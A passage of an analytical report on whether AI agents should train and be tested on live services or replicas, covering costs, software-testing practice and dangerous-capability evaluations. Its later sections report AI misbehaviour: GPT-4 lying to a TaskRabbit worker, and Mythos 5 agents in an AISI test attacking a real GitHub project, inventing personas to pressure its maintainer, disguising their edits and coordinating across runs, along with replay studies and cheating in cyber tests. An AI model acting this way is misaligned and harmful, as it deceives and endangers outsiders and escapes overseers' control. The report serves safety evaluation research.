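Even then, the search experiments would support only letting an agent read live sites during training, not letting it post, book or buy on them. A mistake in one of those actions affects someone outside the experiment.

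## The cost of building a substitute for the real thing

Before an agent can practise on a copy of a hotel site, somebody has to build the copy. The hotel's own site already exists, and the hotel pays to run and maintain it. A developer that wants an agent to practise on hundreds of such services soon may find it easiest to connect the agent to the real ones. This economic argument for live access holds even if an agent learns no more from the real service than from a copy, as long as the real service is cheaper and quicker to use.

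### What a copy costs

A simple replica of a website often costs about $20,000, according to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis. The companies that sell replicas hire overseas developers to reproduce the screens of sites such as DoorDash, a food delivery service. The laboratory pays once and can reuse the replica for later models. Complicated products cost much more. One person Barber and Denain interviewed mentioned about $300,000 for a good copy of an office messaging program like Slack.

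A replica also needs tasks. Interviewees mostly put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task, with rare cases at $20,000. One replica can support hundreds of tasks, and at the usual prices 300 tasks would cost between $60,000 and $600,000. But a developer that trains on the live site has to write tasks too, so live access saves only the cost of building the replica.

Computing can cost more than either. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* estimates that one training run costs $480 per long task, if the model makes 64 attempts of 500,000 tokens each at $15 per million tokens. Using the task in five runs brings the total to $2,400. Mechanize sells environments, so it gains if expensive tasks look like good value, and a laboratory that runs its own model may well pay less than $15. Even at a tenth of the estimate, the computing for 300 tasks would cost $72,000, more than three times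 the price of the replica.

Time and quality are probably harder to buy. Kourabi and Patel write that laboratories outsource much of the work of copying websites because it can be slow. Founders of environment companies told Barber and Denain that finding experts to write tasks is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. One said this difficulty was the constraint on the company's revenue. A laboratory therefore can't spend ten times as much and expect ten times as many useful environments next month. These limits support the economic argument better than the price of a replica does.

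Realistic content takes even more work. WOWO's *AI Companies Are Creating Fictional Workplaces to Train the Next Generation*, which summarises a report in The Atlantic, describes Cirrus Sleep, a fictional pillow manufacturer. The data company Turing gave it financial records, staff reviews, internal emails and office gossip. Other developers buy real material. Jacobs's *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups* reports that SimpleClosure, which helps failed start-ups close down, has arranged nearly 100 sales of their internal data for $10,000 to $100,000 per company.

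### What laboratories spend

Kourabi and Patel report that OpenAI bought hundreds of replica sites to develop ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates websites for its users. At $20,000 each, 300 sites would cost $6 million. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026, and $6 million is about 0.03% of that. A company of that size can hardly have needed to use live sites because of the price of simple replicas, though the price could matter to a university group.

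Total spending is less certain. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report by The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. Wing VC, in *RL Environments for Agentic AI*, estimated that Anthropic was actually spending only tens of millions of dollars a year on coding and computer-use environments, and expected laboratory spending to grow three to five times into 2026. If Anthropic started from $50 million, fivefold growth would give $250 million. Wing VC has a stake in this market. According to Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, the firm invested in Bespoke Labs, which builds environments, as did people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta.

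The news site ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion in 2025 and $8 billion in 2030. Those figures include pay for human experts, so they aren't comparable with the estimates for Anthropic. Investors, at least, expect the demand to last. Palazzolo reports in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data* that they valued Fleet, a two-year-old seller of environments, at $750 million.

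Some of this money pays for exclusivity. Two founders told Barber and Denain that an environment costs four to five times as much if the seller agrees not to sell it to anyone else. If the ordinary price of a replica is $20,000, a laboratory that pays $80,000 to $100,000 is spending most of it to keep competitors from training on the same material. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* says that selling a finished environment to another customer costs practically nothing, so laboratories that shared replicas could have many more of them for the same money. It also notes that an environment loses value as models improve, so a buyer may have limited time to get full use from it.

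### What live services cost

Many commercial sites don't allow this kind of training. Div Garg, whose company AGI copies popular websites, says in The Star's *Silicon Valley builds Amazon and Gmail copycats to train AI agents* (2025) that developers want to run thousands of agents at once, but "if you do that on a real website, you will get blocked." Amazon and Airbnb often bar automated visitors, especially ones that repeat the same task. Kourabi and Patel add that Google has lowered the limits on automated collection from products such as Gmail.

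Live access is therefore a poor default for the sites developers most want to copy. It is easier on sites that tolerate automated traffic or can't stop it.

When developers can buy access, the fees add up. One Google search costs a little under a cent at the prices in *ZeroSearch*. Even the lowest estimate of the fees that *LiteResearcher* avoided would have paid for about three simple replicas.

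Live pages also load much more slowly than stored ones. If the training program waits for every attempt to finish before updating the model, expensive processors may sit idle while the last pages load. The program can reduce this waste by giving the idle processors other attempts to work on. ChinaTalk cites a study in which the model's attempts took up more than 70% of the time in reinforcement learning, so delays there slow the longest part of the process.

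Tasks on live sites can also break when the site changes. Mechanize estimates that one run of 64 attempts on a broken task would waste $480, and a person would then have to repair a task that may have cost $2,000.

### A break-even calculation

The numbers in this illustration are invented, except for the price of the replica. Suppose a replica costs $20,000, and an episode on it costs the developer $0.04 less than an episode on the live site, after all fees and running costs. That is roughly the price of four or five searches. The replica pays for itself after:

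$20,000 ÷ $0.04 = 500,000 episodes

Mechanize assumes 64 attempts per run and five runs, so each task provides 320 episodes. The developer would need about 1,560 tasks for this one site to reach 500,000 episodes. A replica usually supports hundreds of tasks, so a developer that considers only its own costs might keep using the live site.

Now suppose each live episode also causes an expected harm of $0.04 to other people. Expected harm is the size of the harm multiplied by its probability. The $0.04 could come from a little unwanted traffic in every episode, or from one chance in 25 million of doing $1 million of damage. If the calculation includes it, the replica saves $0.08 per episode and pays for itself after:

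$20,000 ÷ ($0.04 + $0.04) = 250,000 episodes

That takes about 780 tasks, which one replica might support. The table shows how many episodes are needed with other values if the developer's saving stays at $0.04.

| Expected harm per live episode | Replica costing $20,000 | Replica costing $300,000 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 500,000 | 7,500,000 |
| $0.004 | 455,000 | 6,820,000 |
| $0.04 | 250,000 | 3,750,000 |
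| $0.40 | 45,000 | 682,000 |

The decision depends mostly on large harms and hardly at all on small ones. This makes it difficult, because a developer can look up the price of a search but has to guess the chance of a rare and expensive accident.

### Harm outside the developer's budget

Economists call a cost an externality when it falls on someone who had no part in the decision. Suppose the developer plans 300,000 episodes. Using the live site costs it an extra $12,000 (300,000 × $0.04), while the replica costs $20,000. The live site also causes an expected $12,000 of harm to others, which brings its full cost to $24,000, or $4,000 more than the replica. The developer still chooses the live site because it pays only half of that cost.

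If the live site is free and fast, a replica saves the developer nothing. But with the same expected harm of $0.04 per episode, the replica would still be worth its price to society as a whole after 500,000 episodes.

The harm costs the developer money if a court awards damages, bad publicity drives customers away, or the developer has to stop work. A site's owner can also sue, as Amazon has sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shops on Amazon's site. Volunteers who run a small software project can seldom afford to sue, so the harm that developers don't pay for may fall mostly on people who are badly placed to object.

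Agreements with product owners can solve part of the problem. Barber and Denain list partnerships between laboratories and product companies, such as Anthropic's with Benchling, which makes software for biologists, and OpenAI's with Shopify and Stripe. Barber and Denain don't know the details, but they think the product companies often help make environments or tasks. An owner can also provide a test system and charge for the traffic under the contract.

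One reply is that laboratories already lose money and time because of the harm their agents do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays" from securing its research systems after the Hugging Face incident, including a two-week pause in some training. It also estimates that monitoring a model adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run it.

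Such costs can be large enough to change the calculation. If a pause cost a laboratory $40 million and each live episode had a one-in-a-billion chance of causing one, the expected cost would be $0.04 per episode. A laboratory that foresaw this would reach the figure of 250,000 episodes by considering only its own losses.

The reply is right about serious incidents that become public, but it is much weaker for an overloaded hobby site or a stray forum comment, because neither is likely to stop a training run. How much a pause hurts the laboratory also depends on its schedule rather than on the victim's loss, and the pause doesn't compensate the victim. Replicas wouldn't remove all of OpenAI's new expenses either, because OpenAI requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning with tools on its stronger models, with no exception for runs without a network connection.

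Copies can also harm outsiders. United Airlines sent AGI a takedown notice over a replica that used the airline's name and logo, and AGI removed both. Robin Feldman, a law professor, told The Star that training on such copies could violate copyright, though courts may eventually allow it. Selling a failed company's messages exposes its former employees, who may be identifiable even after the seller removes their names. A full accounting would subtract these harms from those the copy prevents.

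### Whether cheapness was the motive

A laboratory might choose live access to avoid the cost of building a substitute, but most of the evidence about whether any laboratory did so for this reason comes from outsiders.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune that physically separating data centres from the internet would mean stationing research teams inside them. *OpenAI Cuts Off Frontier AI Models From Live Internet* reports that he doubted the extra security would justify the cost for a company that did this alone. But separating a whole data centre is much more drastic than denying a connection to the agents inside it, so his view is little evidence of what replicas or stored pages would cost.

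In September 2026, an anonymous security engineer at OpenAI wrote that training needs many different resources and tools, and that the environments are harder to protect because thousands of researchers build, change and test them. The engineer still considered the problem solvable. The engineer described complexity and demands on researchers' time, but did not say that OpenAI used live services because copies were too expensive.

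Barber and Denain's interviewees explain what environments cost and why laboratories buy them, but none of those quoted gives the price of copies as a reason for using live access. OpenAI's August post describes the expense of securing its systems but doesn't explain why the company had connected its agents.

OpenAI has since built a large offline store of web pages, and Engadget reports that the company considers the live internet unnecessary for training and "most evaluation". OpenAI could evidently afford a substitute by October 2026. It may have waited because of the cost, because live access was convenient, or because it thought the risk was small. Cheaper replicas would help prevent a repeat if cost was the obstacle, but a laboratory that underestimated the risk would have had little reason to buy even cheap ones.

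## What software testing learned from mocks and hermetic builds

Long before AI agents existed, programmers had to choose between testing with a real service and testing with a copy. A programmer testing a shop's software doesn't want every test to charge a credit card or email a customer. Programmers therefore built stand-ins, learned how these can mislead, and found partial remedies. Agent developers can use much of this experience, but it comes from testing programs that don't choose their own actions or learn from the tests.

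### Stubs, fakes, mocks and recordings

Meszaros (2007), in *Test Double Patterns*, calls any stand-in for a real component a test double, after the stunt double in films. Many programmers call all test doubles mocks, but Meszaros uses "mock" for only one kind.

Fowler (2007), in *Mocks Aren't Stubs*, uses the same vocabulary and explains it with a shop. A customer orders 51 bottles of whisky, the warehouse has 50, and the software should send an email about the unfilled order. The programmer wants to test this without emailing a real customer, and can choose between several doubles:

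- Stub: returns prepared answers. A stub of the warehouse might report too little stock whatever the order.
- Fake: really works, but takes a shortcut that makes it unsuitable for customers. A fake mail server might keep every inbox in memory, so that the test can send a message and then open the inbox.
- Mock: checks the calls it receives. The programmer states in advance which calls the software should make, such as exactly one request to send a message, and the test fails if the software makes different ones.
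- Recorded response: a reply that the real service once gave, which the test returns when the software makes the same request again.

In Fowler's example, a stub of the mail service keeps each message in a list, and the test checks that the list contains one message. Fowler points out that this doesn't show that the message was for the right person.

A stub usually doesn't store what a program saves. In *Test Doubles*, Trenk and Bly describe a program that saves an item in a database and then tries to retrieve it. A fake can return the saved item, but a stub can only return an answer written in advance. Tools simulated by a language model can have a similar problem, as with the customer whose new address might be gone twenty steps later. A mock can confirm that the program made a request, but not that the real service would have accepted it. Trenk and Bly prefer to check the resulting state,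 as Anthropic's flight-booking test does by looking for the reservation in the database.

### Unit, integration and end-to-end tests

A unit test checks a small piece of a program, such as the function that compares an order with the stock. An integration test checks that several pieces work together, for example that filling an order reduces the number of bottles recorded in the warehouse database. An end-to-end test runs the whole system, from a user's request to the response, for example by placing an order through the shop's website and checking what comes back.

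In *Larger Testing*, a chapter of *Software Engineering at Google*, Graves explains why a company needs more than one kind of test. Unit tests are fast and reliable, but they often replace everything around the code they check with stand-ins, so they miss faults that arise between components. They also miss wrong settings, and Graves names configuration changes as the leading cause of Google's major outages. Larger tests can catch these faults, but they take longer and fail at random more often, so Google wants the great majority of its tests to be unit tests.

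Small inaccuracies in test doubles add up. In Graves's example, a tester replaces two servers with doubles that are each accurate 10% of the time. Both are accurate in only 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of cases, which leaves a 99% chance of a mismatch. Even ten doubles that are each accurate 95% of the time have a 1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 40% chance of at least one mismatch, if their errors are independent. An agent's environment could easily contain ten simulated tools.

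### Hermetic builds

A build turns source code into a program that a computer can run. According to the documentation for Bazel, a build tool from Google, a hermetic build always produces the same output from the same code and settings, whatever else is on the computer. For the weather program, it would work like this:

1. The developer declares the inputs, including the program's own files and the exact versions of its libraries and build tools.
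2. Bazel obtains its own copies of the tools and libraries instead of using the ones already on the computer. It identifies inputs by a fingerprint of their contents, as a lock file can, so that any change shows.
3. For each step of the build, Bazel copies the declared inputs into a separate folder and runs the tool there. VirtusLab's *Sandboxing* explains that Bazel leaves out undeclared files. A step that secretly depends on one should therefore fail.
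4. Bazel keeps the declared outputs. If the inputs are the same next time, it can reuse the stored result.

A developer can test whether a build is reproducible by running it twice, preferably on different computers, and comparing the fingerprints of the results. The fingerprints will differ if the build writes the current time into a file. They also often differ because the build uses tools that come with the operating system.

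As with an agent's packages, somebody still has to download the tools and libraries before a hermetic build starts. A build that uses Bazel may still use outside services after that, because the rules that bring in outside code can run almost anything.

### Hermetic servers

On Google's testing blog, Chaitali Narla and Diego Salas (2012) apply the same idea to servers. A server is hermetic if it works on a single machine with no network connection. Most servers don't, because they call other servers. The shop's server might call one for payments and another for stock.

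To make the server hermetic, its programmers let whoever starts it choose which other servers it connects to, so that a test can substitute its own. They package fixed files with the server and let the test replace the database with a small one in memory. They also put test doubles on connections that the test shouldn't use, to confirm that they stay unused. The test then starts all the necessary servers on one machine, sends a request and checks the response.

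*How we use Hermetic Ephemeral Test Environments at Google to reduce Test Flakiness* (Google, 2023) describes starting a fresh copy of the system for a test and deleting it afterwards, so tests can't overwrite each other's data. A test can also safely make calls that have a lasting effect, such as a payment, because nobody else uses that copy. An agent's episode in a new sandbox works almost the same way.

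The drawback is that a complicated system can take 10 to 30 minutes to start. At 20 minutes each, start-up alone would take about 43 hours of machine time for 128 attempts at one task. Google starts some copies in advance, replaces slow parts with test doubles, and sometimes lets several tests share a copy, which makes them less isolated.

Graves observes that isolation and fidelity often conflict. An in-memory database holds less than the real one, and a private copy of the shop has no other customers. At a company of Google's size, running a separate copy of every connected service is practically impossible, so some tests combine private and shared parts.

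### Tests that pass and fail without a code change

A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same code. Avoiding flakiness is one of the main practical reasons to isolate tests. For example, a test that reads a web page may fail because the site is overloaded or somebody has edited the page.

*Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them* (Micco, 2016) reports that about 1.5% of all test runs gave a flaky result and almost 16% of tests were flaky to some degree. Flaky tests were involved in 84% of the cases where a passing test began to fail. An average project had about 1,000 tests, all of which had to pass before a release, so around 15 would probably fail because of flakiness. Programmers learned to ignore failures, including some real ones.

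Outside services cause only part of this flakiness. Micco also lists faulty testing machines, and programs whose parts run at the same time in an unpredictable order. These problems can occur on an isolated computer too. Google reported in 2023 that private copies had significantly reduced flakiness in its integration tests, but gave no figure.

Tests that operate a browser or a phone fail at random more often than other tests. In a separate set of Google figures, not comparable with Micco's, 1.65% of all tests were flaky. So were 10.45% of tests using the Java version of WebDriver, a tool that controls a browser, and 25.46% of tests using a simulated Android phone. The tools may not be the cause, because a test's size predicted flakiness better than its tool did. Agents that click through websites may well face the same problem, since their tasks tend to be long and involve many parts.

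Google's programmers can rerun failed tests, or mark a test so that it reports a failure only after failing three times in a row. If a change breaks a 15-minute test marked this way, the failure isn't reported for 45 minutes. Another tool removes very flaky tests from the required set, which can hide a fault in the program. When a reader asked how often flaky tests were due to real faults, Google (2016) replied that it kept no accurate count.

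Rerunning tests is riskier when the result is a training reward. Suppose an agent's wrong patch passes the tests 30% of the time. If one pass in three runs is enough, the patch earns the reward about 66% of the time (1 − 0.7³). Requiring three passes cuts this to about 3%, but also rejects more correct patches when the tests are flaky. Fixing the cause of flaky tests is therefore worth more effort in training than in ordinary development.

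### When a double is wrong

A double is based on what its author believes about the real service, and the author may be mistaken. Graves points out that the engineer who writes a mock usually didn't write the service it replaces. At Google, that engineer normally also writes the program being tested, so one misunderstanding can affect both the program and the double, and the test still passes. The builder of the copied weather service made this kind of mistake by supplying a rainfall figure for every town.

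A correct double can also go out of date. Suppose the weather service starts giving rainfall in centimetres instead of millimetres. The double still gives millimetres, so every test passes, and nothing alerts the programmer that the program now shows users a tenth of the expected rain.

Trenk and Bly describe how engineers at Google used mocks nearly everywhere once tools for creating them became available. After several years, the engineers realised that tests with mocks needed constant maintenance and rarely found bugs. Many engineers there now avoid mocking tools, and Trenk and Bly recommend using the real component when it is fast and predictable. This is probably easier at Google than at a smaller company, because Google owns many of the services its programs use.

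One remedy is for the owner of the service to maintain a fake of it, since the owner knows when the service changes and can update the fake to match. Trenk and Bly add that a fake should raise an error if a program makes a request the fake doesn't support. Google advises programmers to use a fake first, then a hermetic server, and mocks last. Programmers who have only mocks should add end-to-end tests to check the real calls. This works well inside one company, but an outside company may see no reason to write a fake for somebody else's tests.

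Contract tests check whether a double still behaves like the real service. In Trenk and Bly's version, the fake's owner runs the same tests on the fake and on the real service. A contract test for the weather service might request the forecast for a dry town and check that the rainfall figure is missing, which would expose a fake that returned zero. In Graves's version, the programmers who use a service write down some requests and the replies they rely on, and the service's owner checks that the service still gives those replies.

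Contract tests cover only the cases that somebody wrote down. Graves cites Hyrum's Law, which says that users come to depend on everything a service visibly does, including things its owner never promised. A programmer can also change a test double without noticing that it now contradicts the contract tests, as The Code Whisperer's *Who Tests the Contract Tests* notes.

The remaining faults are a reason to keep a few tests without doubles. Meszaros recommends at least one, and Fowler insists on tests of the whole system whichever doubles a team uses. But Graves advises against automated tests that call another company's live service, because the company may have no test system and the traffic may cost money. Google runs small regular checks, called probers, on its own live services, for example doing a search and confirming that a result comes back. Probers usually only read data, because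 one that writes data can disrupt later checks or have effects that users see.

### The HBO Max test email

In June 2021, the streaming service HBO Max sent subscribers an email with the subject "Integration Test Email #1". Its one line of text said that only integration tests used the template. The company apologised on Twitter for sending an empty test email to part of its mailing list and said an intern had done it. The apology didn't explain how a test message had reached real addresses.

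Whatever the technical mistake was, a stub like Fowler's would have kept the message from reaching subscribers by storing it in a list on the test machine. A real mail service restricted to the company's own test addresses would also have protected subscribers, and it would have let the programmers check that messages arrived.

The email did little harm because its content was innocuous and everybody received the same message. An agent with access to the same mailing list could write something different to each subscriber, and nobody would have seen the text beforehand.

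### What carries over to agents

Layered testing is probably the practice that transfers best to AI agents. A developer can run most episodes with test doubles on an isolated machine, fewer on a complete private copy of the system, and a handful on the real service, with the owner's agreement and a person watching. The live episodes are then mainly a check on how well the copy matches the real service. If an agent completes 80 of 100 bookings on a copied hotel site but only 6 of 20 on the real one, the copy probably lacks something important.

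Test accounts are useful too. Around 2002, Gmail's developers had a script that started a complete Gmail on a local machine with invented users. A tester can also open accounts on a live service and let a program act only through those. Unlike a script, which writes to the address its author typed, an agent can write to any address it finds, so its account should be able to send messages only to other test accounts.

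Testing with recorded traffic only partly carries over to AI agents. At Google, a large test calls the real services and saves their replies, and smaller tests replay them. Requests may contain a date or a random number, so a matching rule decides which saved reply fits. If a program sends a request that matches no saved reply, the test fails and the engineer has to run the large test again.

An agent sends unexpected requests much more often than an ordinary program. If each request has a 95% chance of matching the recording, an agent that makes 20 requests finds a match for all of them only 0.95^20 = 36% of the time. Recording the missing replies means contacting the real service again. StableToolBench avoids this by having a language model write the missing replies, which makes them somewhat less accurate. Recordings work better for short tasks in which most agents need the same few pages.

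### Where the comparison fails

A programmer writing a test double normally knows which functions the program will call, and Meszaros advises building only those that the test needs. An agent, however, may try functions that were left out. Suppose a fake hotel site can take bookings but not cancel them, and the agent books the wrong date and tries to cancel. A programmer would see from the error that the fake was incomplete, but the agent can't be sure. If the episode scores 0, training discourages a sensible attempt to correct a mistake. It would be better for the harness to discard the episode and report the missing function to the developer.

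Agents may also notice that a service is fake. Trenk and Bly write that the tested program shouldn't be able to tell the difference. This is fairly easy to arrange for ordinary software, which reads only what its author programmed it to read. A fake can usually be faster than the real service, for example, without affecting the test. But a language model can use anything it receives as a clue, such as an inbox whose messages all arrived in the same minute, or a shop where every customer has the surname Test. If the agent then acts more or less carefully than it would with real customers, the test is a poor guide to its behaviour in use. Realistic emails and records make the fake harder to recognise, but a developer can't easily prove that no clues remain.

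Unlike ordinary software, an agent in training changes in response to a fake's errors. It can benefit from those errors without recognising that it is dealing with a fake, as in the *SWE-World* run that rewarded invalid solutions.

For this reason, a double that is good enough for a software test may be harmful in training. Trenk and Bly's simplest example is a credit card service that approves every payment. It is adequate for testing whether a program rejects an expired card, which the program should do before contacting the service. Suppose an agent is learning to take payments with this double. Of eight attempts at a task, four check whether the payment succeeded and four don't. Checking takes extra steps, and one of the four attempts that check runs out of time and scores 0. The other seven attempts score 1. Under GRPO, the average advantage is −0.38 for the attempts that check and +0.38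 for those that don't, so the update discourages checking.

Meszaros calls a stub that returns errors on purpose a saboteur. If a saboteur refused the first card and the task required the agent to ask for another, the four careless attempts would fail. If the same careful attempt still ran out of time, the average advantages would be +0.77 for the careful attempts and −0.77 for the careless ones, so the agent would learn to check.

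## Whether tests of dangerous capabilities need real-world access

Software testers run a few tests with real components to catch problems that simulated stand-ins miss. People who test AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as breaking into networks, have a similar reason to want access to real systems. Training on an inaccurate copy of a hotel site makes an agent worse at booking hotels, but testing on an inaccurate copy of a company's network may lead a developer to release a model that is more dangerous than its tests suggested.

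The argument for real-world access has four steps:

1. To decide whether a model is safe to release, a developer needs to know what it could do.
2. Simplified tests can be wrong about that.
3. A model may also behave differently when it suspects a test.
4. So some tests should touch real systems.

"What it could do" can mean ability, which is what a model manages when it tries a task somebody has set, or willingness, which is how often it does something harmful that nobody asked for. One genuine success establishes an ability. Measuring willingness takes many runs because it is a rate, and the result depends on what the agent has been told. Testers have good reason to switch off a model's safety filters when measuring ability, but they should leave them on to learn how a released product behaves.

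### The TaskRabbit worker

Before OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, the Alignment Research Center, whose evaluation team later became METR, tested whether the model could acquire resources and copy itself. In one exercise, the model needed somebody to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated visitors, so it messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4 reports that the model reasoned that it shouldn't reveal that it was one, and told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The worker then solved the puzzle.

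GPT-4 did lie to a real TaskRabbit worker, but much of the rest of the test was staged. The model had no browser, so a researcher carried out its instructions on web pages and described the results. A researcher also suggested TaskRabbit, and the model wrote out its reasoning because it was prompted to.

The exercise therefore showed that GPT-4 could deceive a stranger in a short exchange, but it did not show that the model would find and hire someone without help. The testers could have gotten nearly the same evidence from a volunteer who had agreed to receive messages from both people and models without knowing which were which.

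### Ability without outside contact

Later capability tests used substitutes for real strangers. In April 2025, the UK's AISI published RepliBench, a benchmark for detecting early signs that models can copy themselves. It divides the problem into 20 families of smaller tasks, such as obtaining computing power, copying a model's weights and keeping a copy running, rather than letting a model try to copy itself on the internet. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best of the five models in the original paper, had a success rate above 50% on 15 of the 20 families when given ten attempts at each task. It struggled to pass identity checks and set up copies that would last. That model is old, so its results are weak evidence about current ones.

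Testing the stages of a task separately is most informative when a model fails. If it can't complete a necessary stage under easy conditions, it probably can't complete the whole task, unless the testers overlooked another route. Success at the separate stages is harder to interpret. A model that completes each of four stages in 80% of attempts would complete all four in about 41% of attempts (0.8^4) if the stages were independent, and in fewer if mistakes at one stage caused problems at the next.

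A cyber range avoids this problem by testing the whole sequence on a simulated network. AISI's range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a company. In the spring of 2026, a newer version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed the range in 6 of 10 attempts, according to ARY News' *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It also completed "Cooling Tower", a second range which no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

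AISI learned this without involving anyone outside the institute. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes such a success as a lower bound on what the model can do. It is less clear how far the ability carries over to other settings. A model that completes an undefended range, for example, might still be caught in a well-guarded company. Evaluators could address this by adding defenders to the range, which doesn't require an internet connection.

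A failure does not set an upper limit on an agent's ability, because the agent may have lacked a tool or run out of time. AISI has found that raising the limit on computing changes the measured ability, so some apparent inability comes from the test's settings. Successes also need checking, because AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability tests. An open network connection gives an agent more tools but also more ways to cheat, as with the coding agents that fetched source code over the network.

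### Novices in a laboratory

A test can measure a real outcome without affecting any outside system. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Some could use language models and the internet, and the rest only the internet. Both groups then did physical laboratory work, so their results depended on practical skill as well as on what they had read.

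In the laboratory, 5.2% of the novices with models (about four people) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without (about five people). People had expected models to help because they do well on written biology tests.

The trial had too few successes to detect a moderate effect. A rough 95% interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points in favour of the internet-only group to 6 points in favour of the group with models. A 6-point gain would mean that models nearly doubled the completion rate. The group with models did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, though these differences could be due to chance. The models dated from mid-2025, and no comparable trial of 2026 models seems to exist.

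The trial supports the claim that simplified tests can mislead, since high scores on written questions didn't lead to the expected gain. Here the simplified tests may have overstated the danger, whereas people who argue for live access usually worry about understating it. The trial also needed no contact with anyone who hadn't agreed to take part.

### AISI's live-internet test of July 2026

In July 2026, AISI compared an existing cyber range with a new one in 122 runs using seven models. In each run, an agent had to solve a security challenge, such as finding protected data in a simulated network. The agents worked in virtual machines isolated from AISI's other systems.

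AISI had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that a test without internet access might underestimate the model, because a capable human attacker would have that access, and that the agents needed to download tools. AISI had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous activity in released products. Both choices were common in tests of leading models.

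Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the scope of the test. The table combines AISI's counts with the figure of nine affected Mythos 5 runs from Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). Mythos 5 is an Anthropic model available only to selected organisations, and GPT-5.6 Sol is an OpenAI model.

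| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The other five models did not misbehave in any run, which is weak evidence that they are safe. They averaged about nine runs each, and a model that misbehaves in 10% of runs has a 39% chance (0.9^9) of showing no misbehavior in nine runs.

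A single Mythos 5 agent took most of the actions as part of one sustained effort. It tried to get malicious code into a public software project on GitHub and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer. When someone publicly challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also tried to persuade real people to run harmful files. An agent offered, in messages on GitHub, to collaborate with other agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

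On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system. They stopped all the related evaluations and isolated the machines within about an hour. But general security monitoring had detected the activity only after it happened, because AISI had no dedicated live monitoring of the evaluation.

The agents used a connection that AISI had allowed, so none of them escaped from its sandbox. Their instructions didn't forbid deceiving people or using the internet against outsiders. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task seem impossible to solve within the permitted scope. The faulty prompt doesn't fully explain what happened, because some agents with the necessary instructions also went out of scope. AISI concedes that it had accepted the risk of open access for earlier models and didn't reconsider quickly enough as models improved.

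### What the open connection revealed, and who took the risk

A range contains only the targets its builders put there. Without a connection to GitHub, the agent would have had no maintainer to deceive. AISI writes that it hadn't anticipated that agents would use the connection to target real people.

The live test also showed how some of those people reacted: a maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who suspected it opened it in an isolated environment. These one or two examples are too few to show how often such an attempt would fail, and AISI says the margin was narrow in several cases.

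The cooperation between runs also depended on a public site. AISI could start each run in a new virtual machine, but it couldn't reset GitHub, so later agents came across material from earlier ones. This meant the runs weren't independent, so nine out of 43 isn't a clean estimate of how often Mythos 5 behaves this way.

AISI gained this knowledge, but volunteers and other GitHub users took much of the risk. None of them had agreed to be in a test, and the maintainer had to recognise an attack without being warned. AISI has found no resulting real-world harm, though it says some actions had limited real effects. It worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left and to notify the users they had contacted.

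The discovery was also an accident, made while AISI was comparing two ranges. The stated reason for giving the agents network access was to let them download tools, and a stored set of packages could have met much of that need. AISI was already using finer network controls in all its other evaluations.

### Repeating the incident in simulation

AISI then investigated the same behaviour without contacting anyone. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) took the record of the most serious run up to just before the agent submitted its code. They condensed the record into a summary, as long-running agents normally do when the full text becomes too long. A language model with no internet access then wrote the replies to the agent's tool calls.

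The researchers added to the summary up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the agent was on the real internet. With about four of these statements, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would be harmful and out of scope. But when it resumed the task with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 runs. When the summary also contained a section with instructions not to attack, it still continued in 3 of 25 runs.

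This result shows a gap between what a model knows and what it does. A tester who only asked questions would have concluded that Mythos 5 understood the situation and would stop. Five other models also attacked in situations where they said attacking would harm real people, though for three of them the gap was slight or absent when the question was only whether the maintainer was real.

Anthropic ran its own replays. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models.

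AISI also tested whether the behaviour was specific to one incident. Järviniemi and colleagues used 100 invented scenarios in which an agent is stuck on a security challenge and outside software projects appear to be within reach. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model attempted the final stage of an attack on an outsider. The last column gives the percentage in which the model wrote in its reasoning that its tool results were made up. Mythos 5 and the first four models listed after GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol are Anthropic's.

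| Model | Attempted the final stage | Main stated reason for not doing so | Stated that tool results were made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful | 24% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles | Under 10% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
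| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful | Under 10% |
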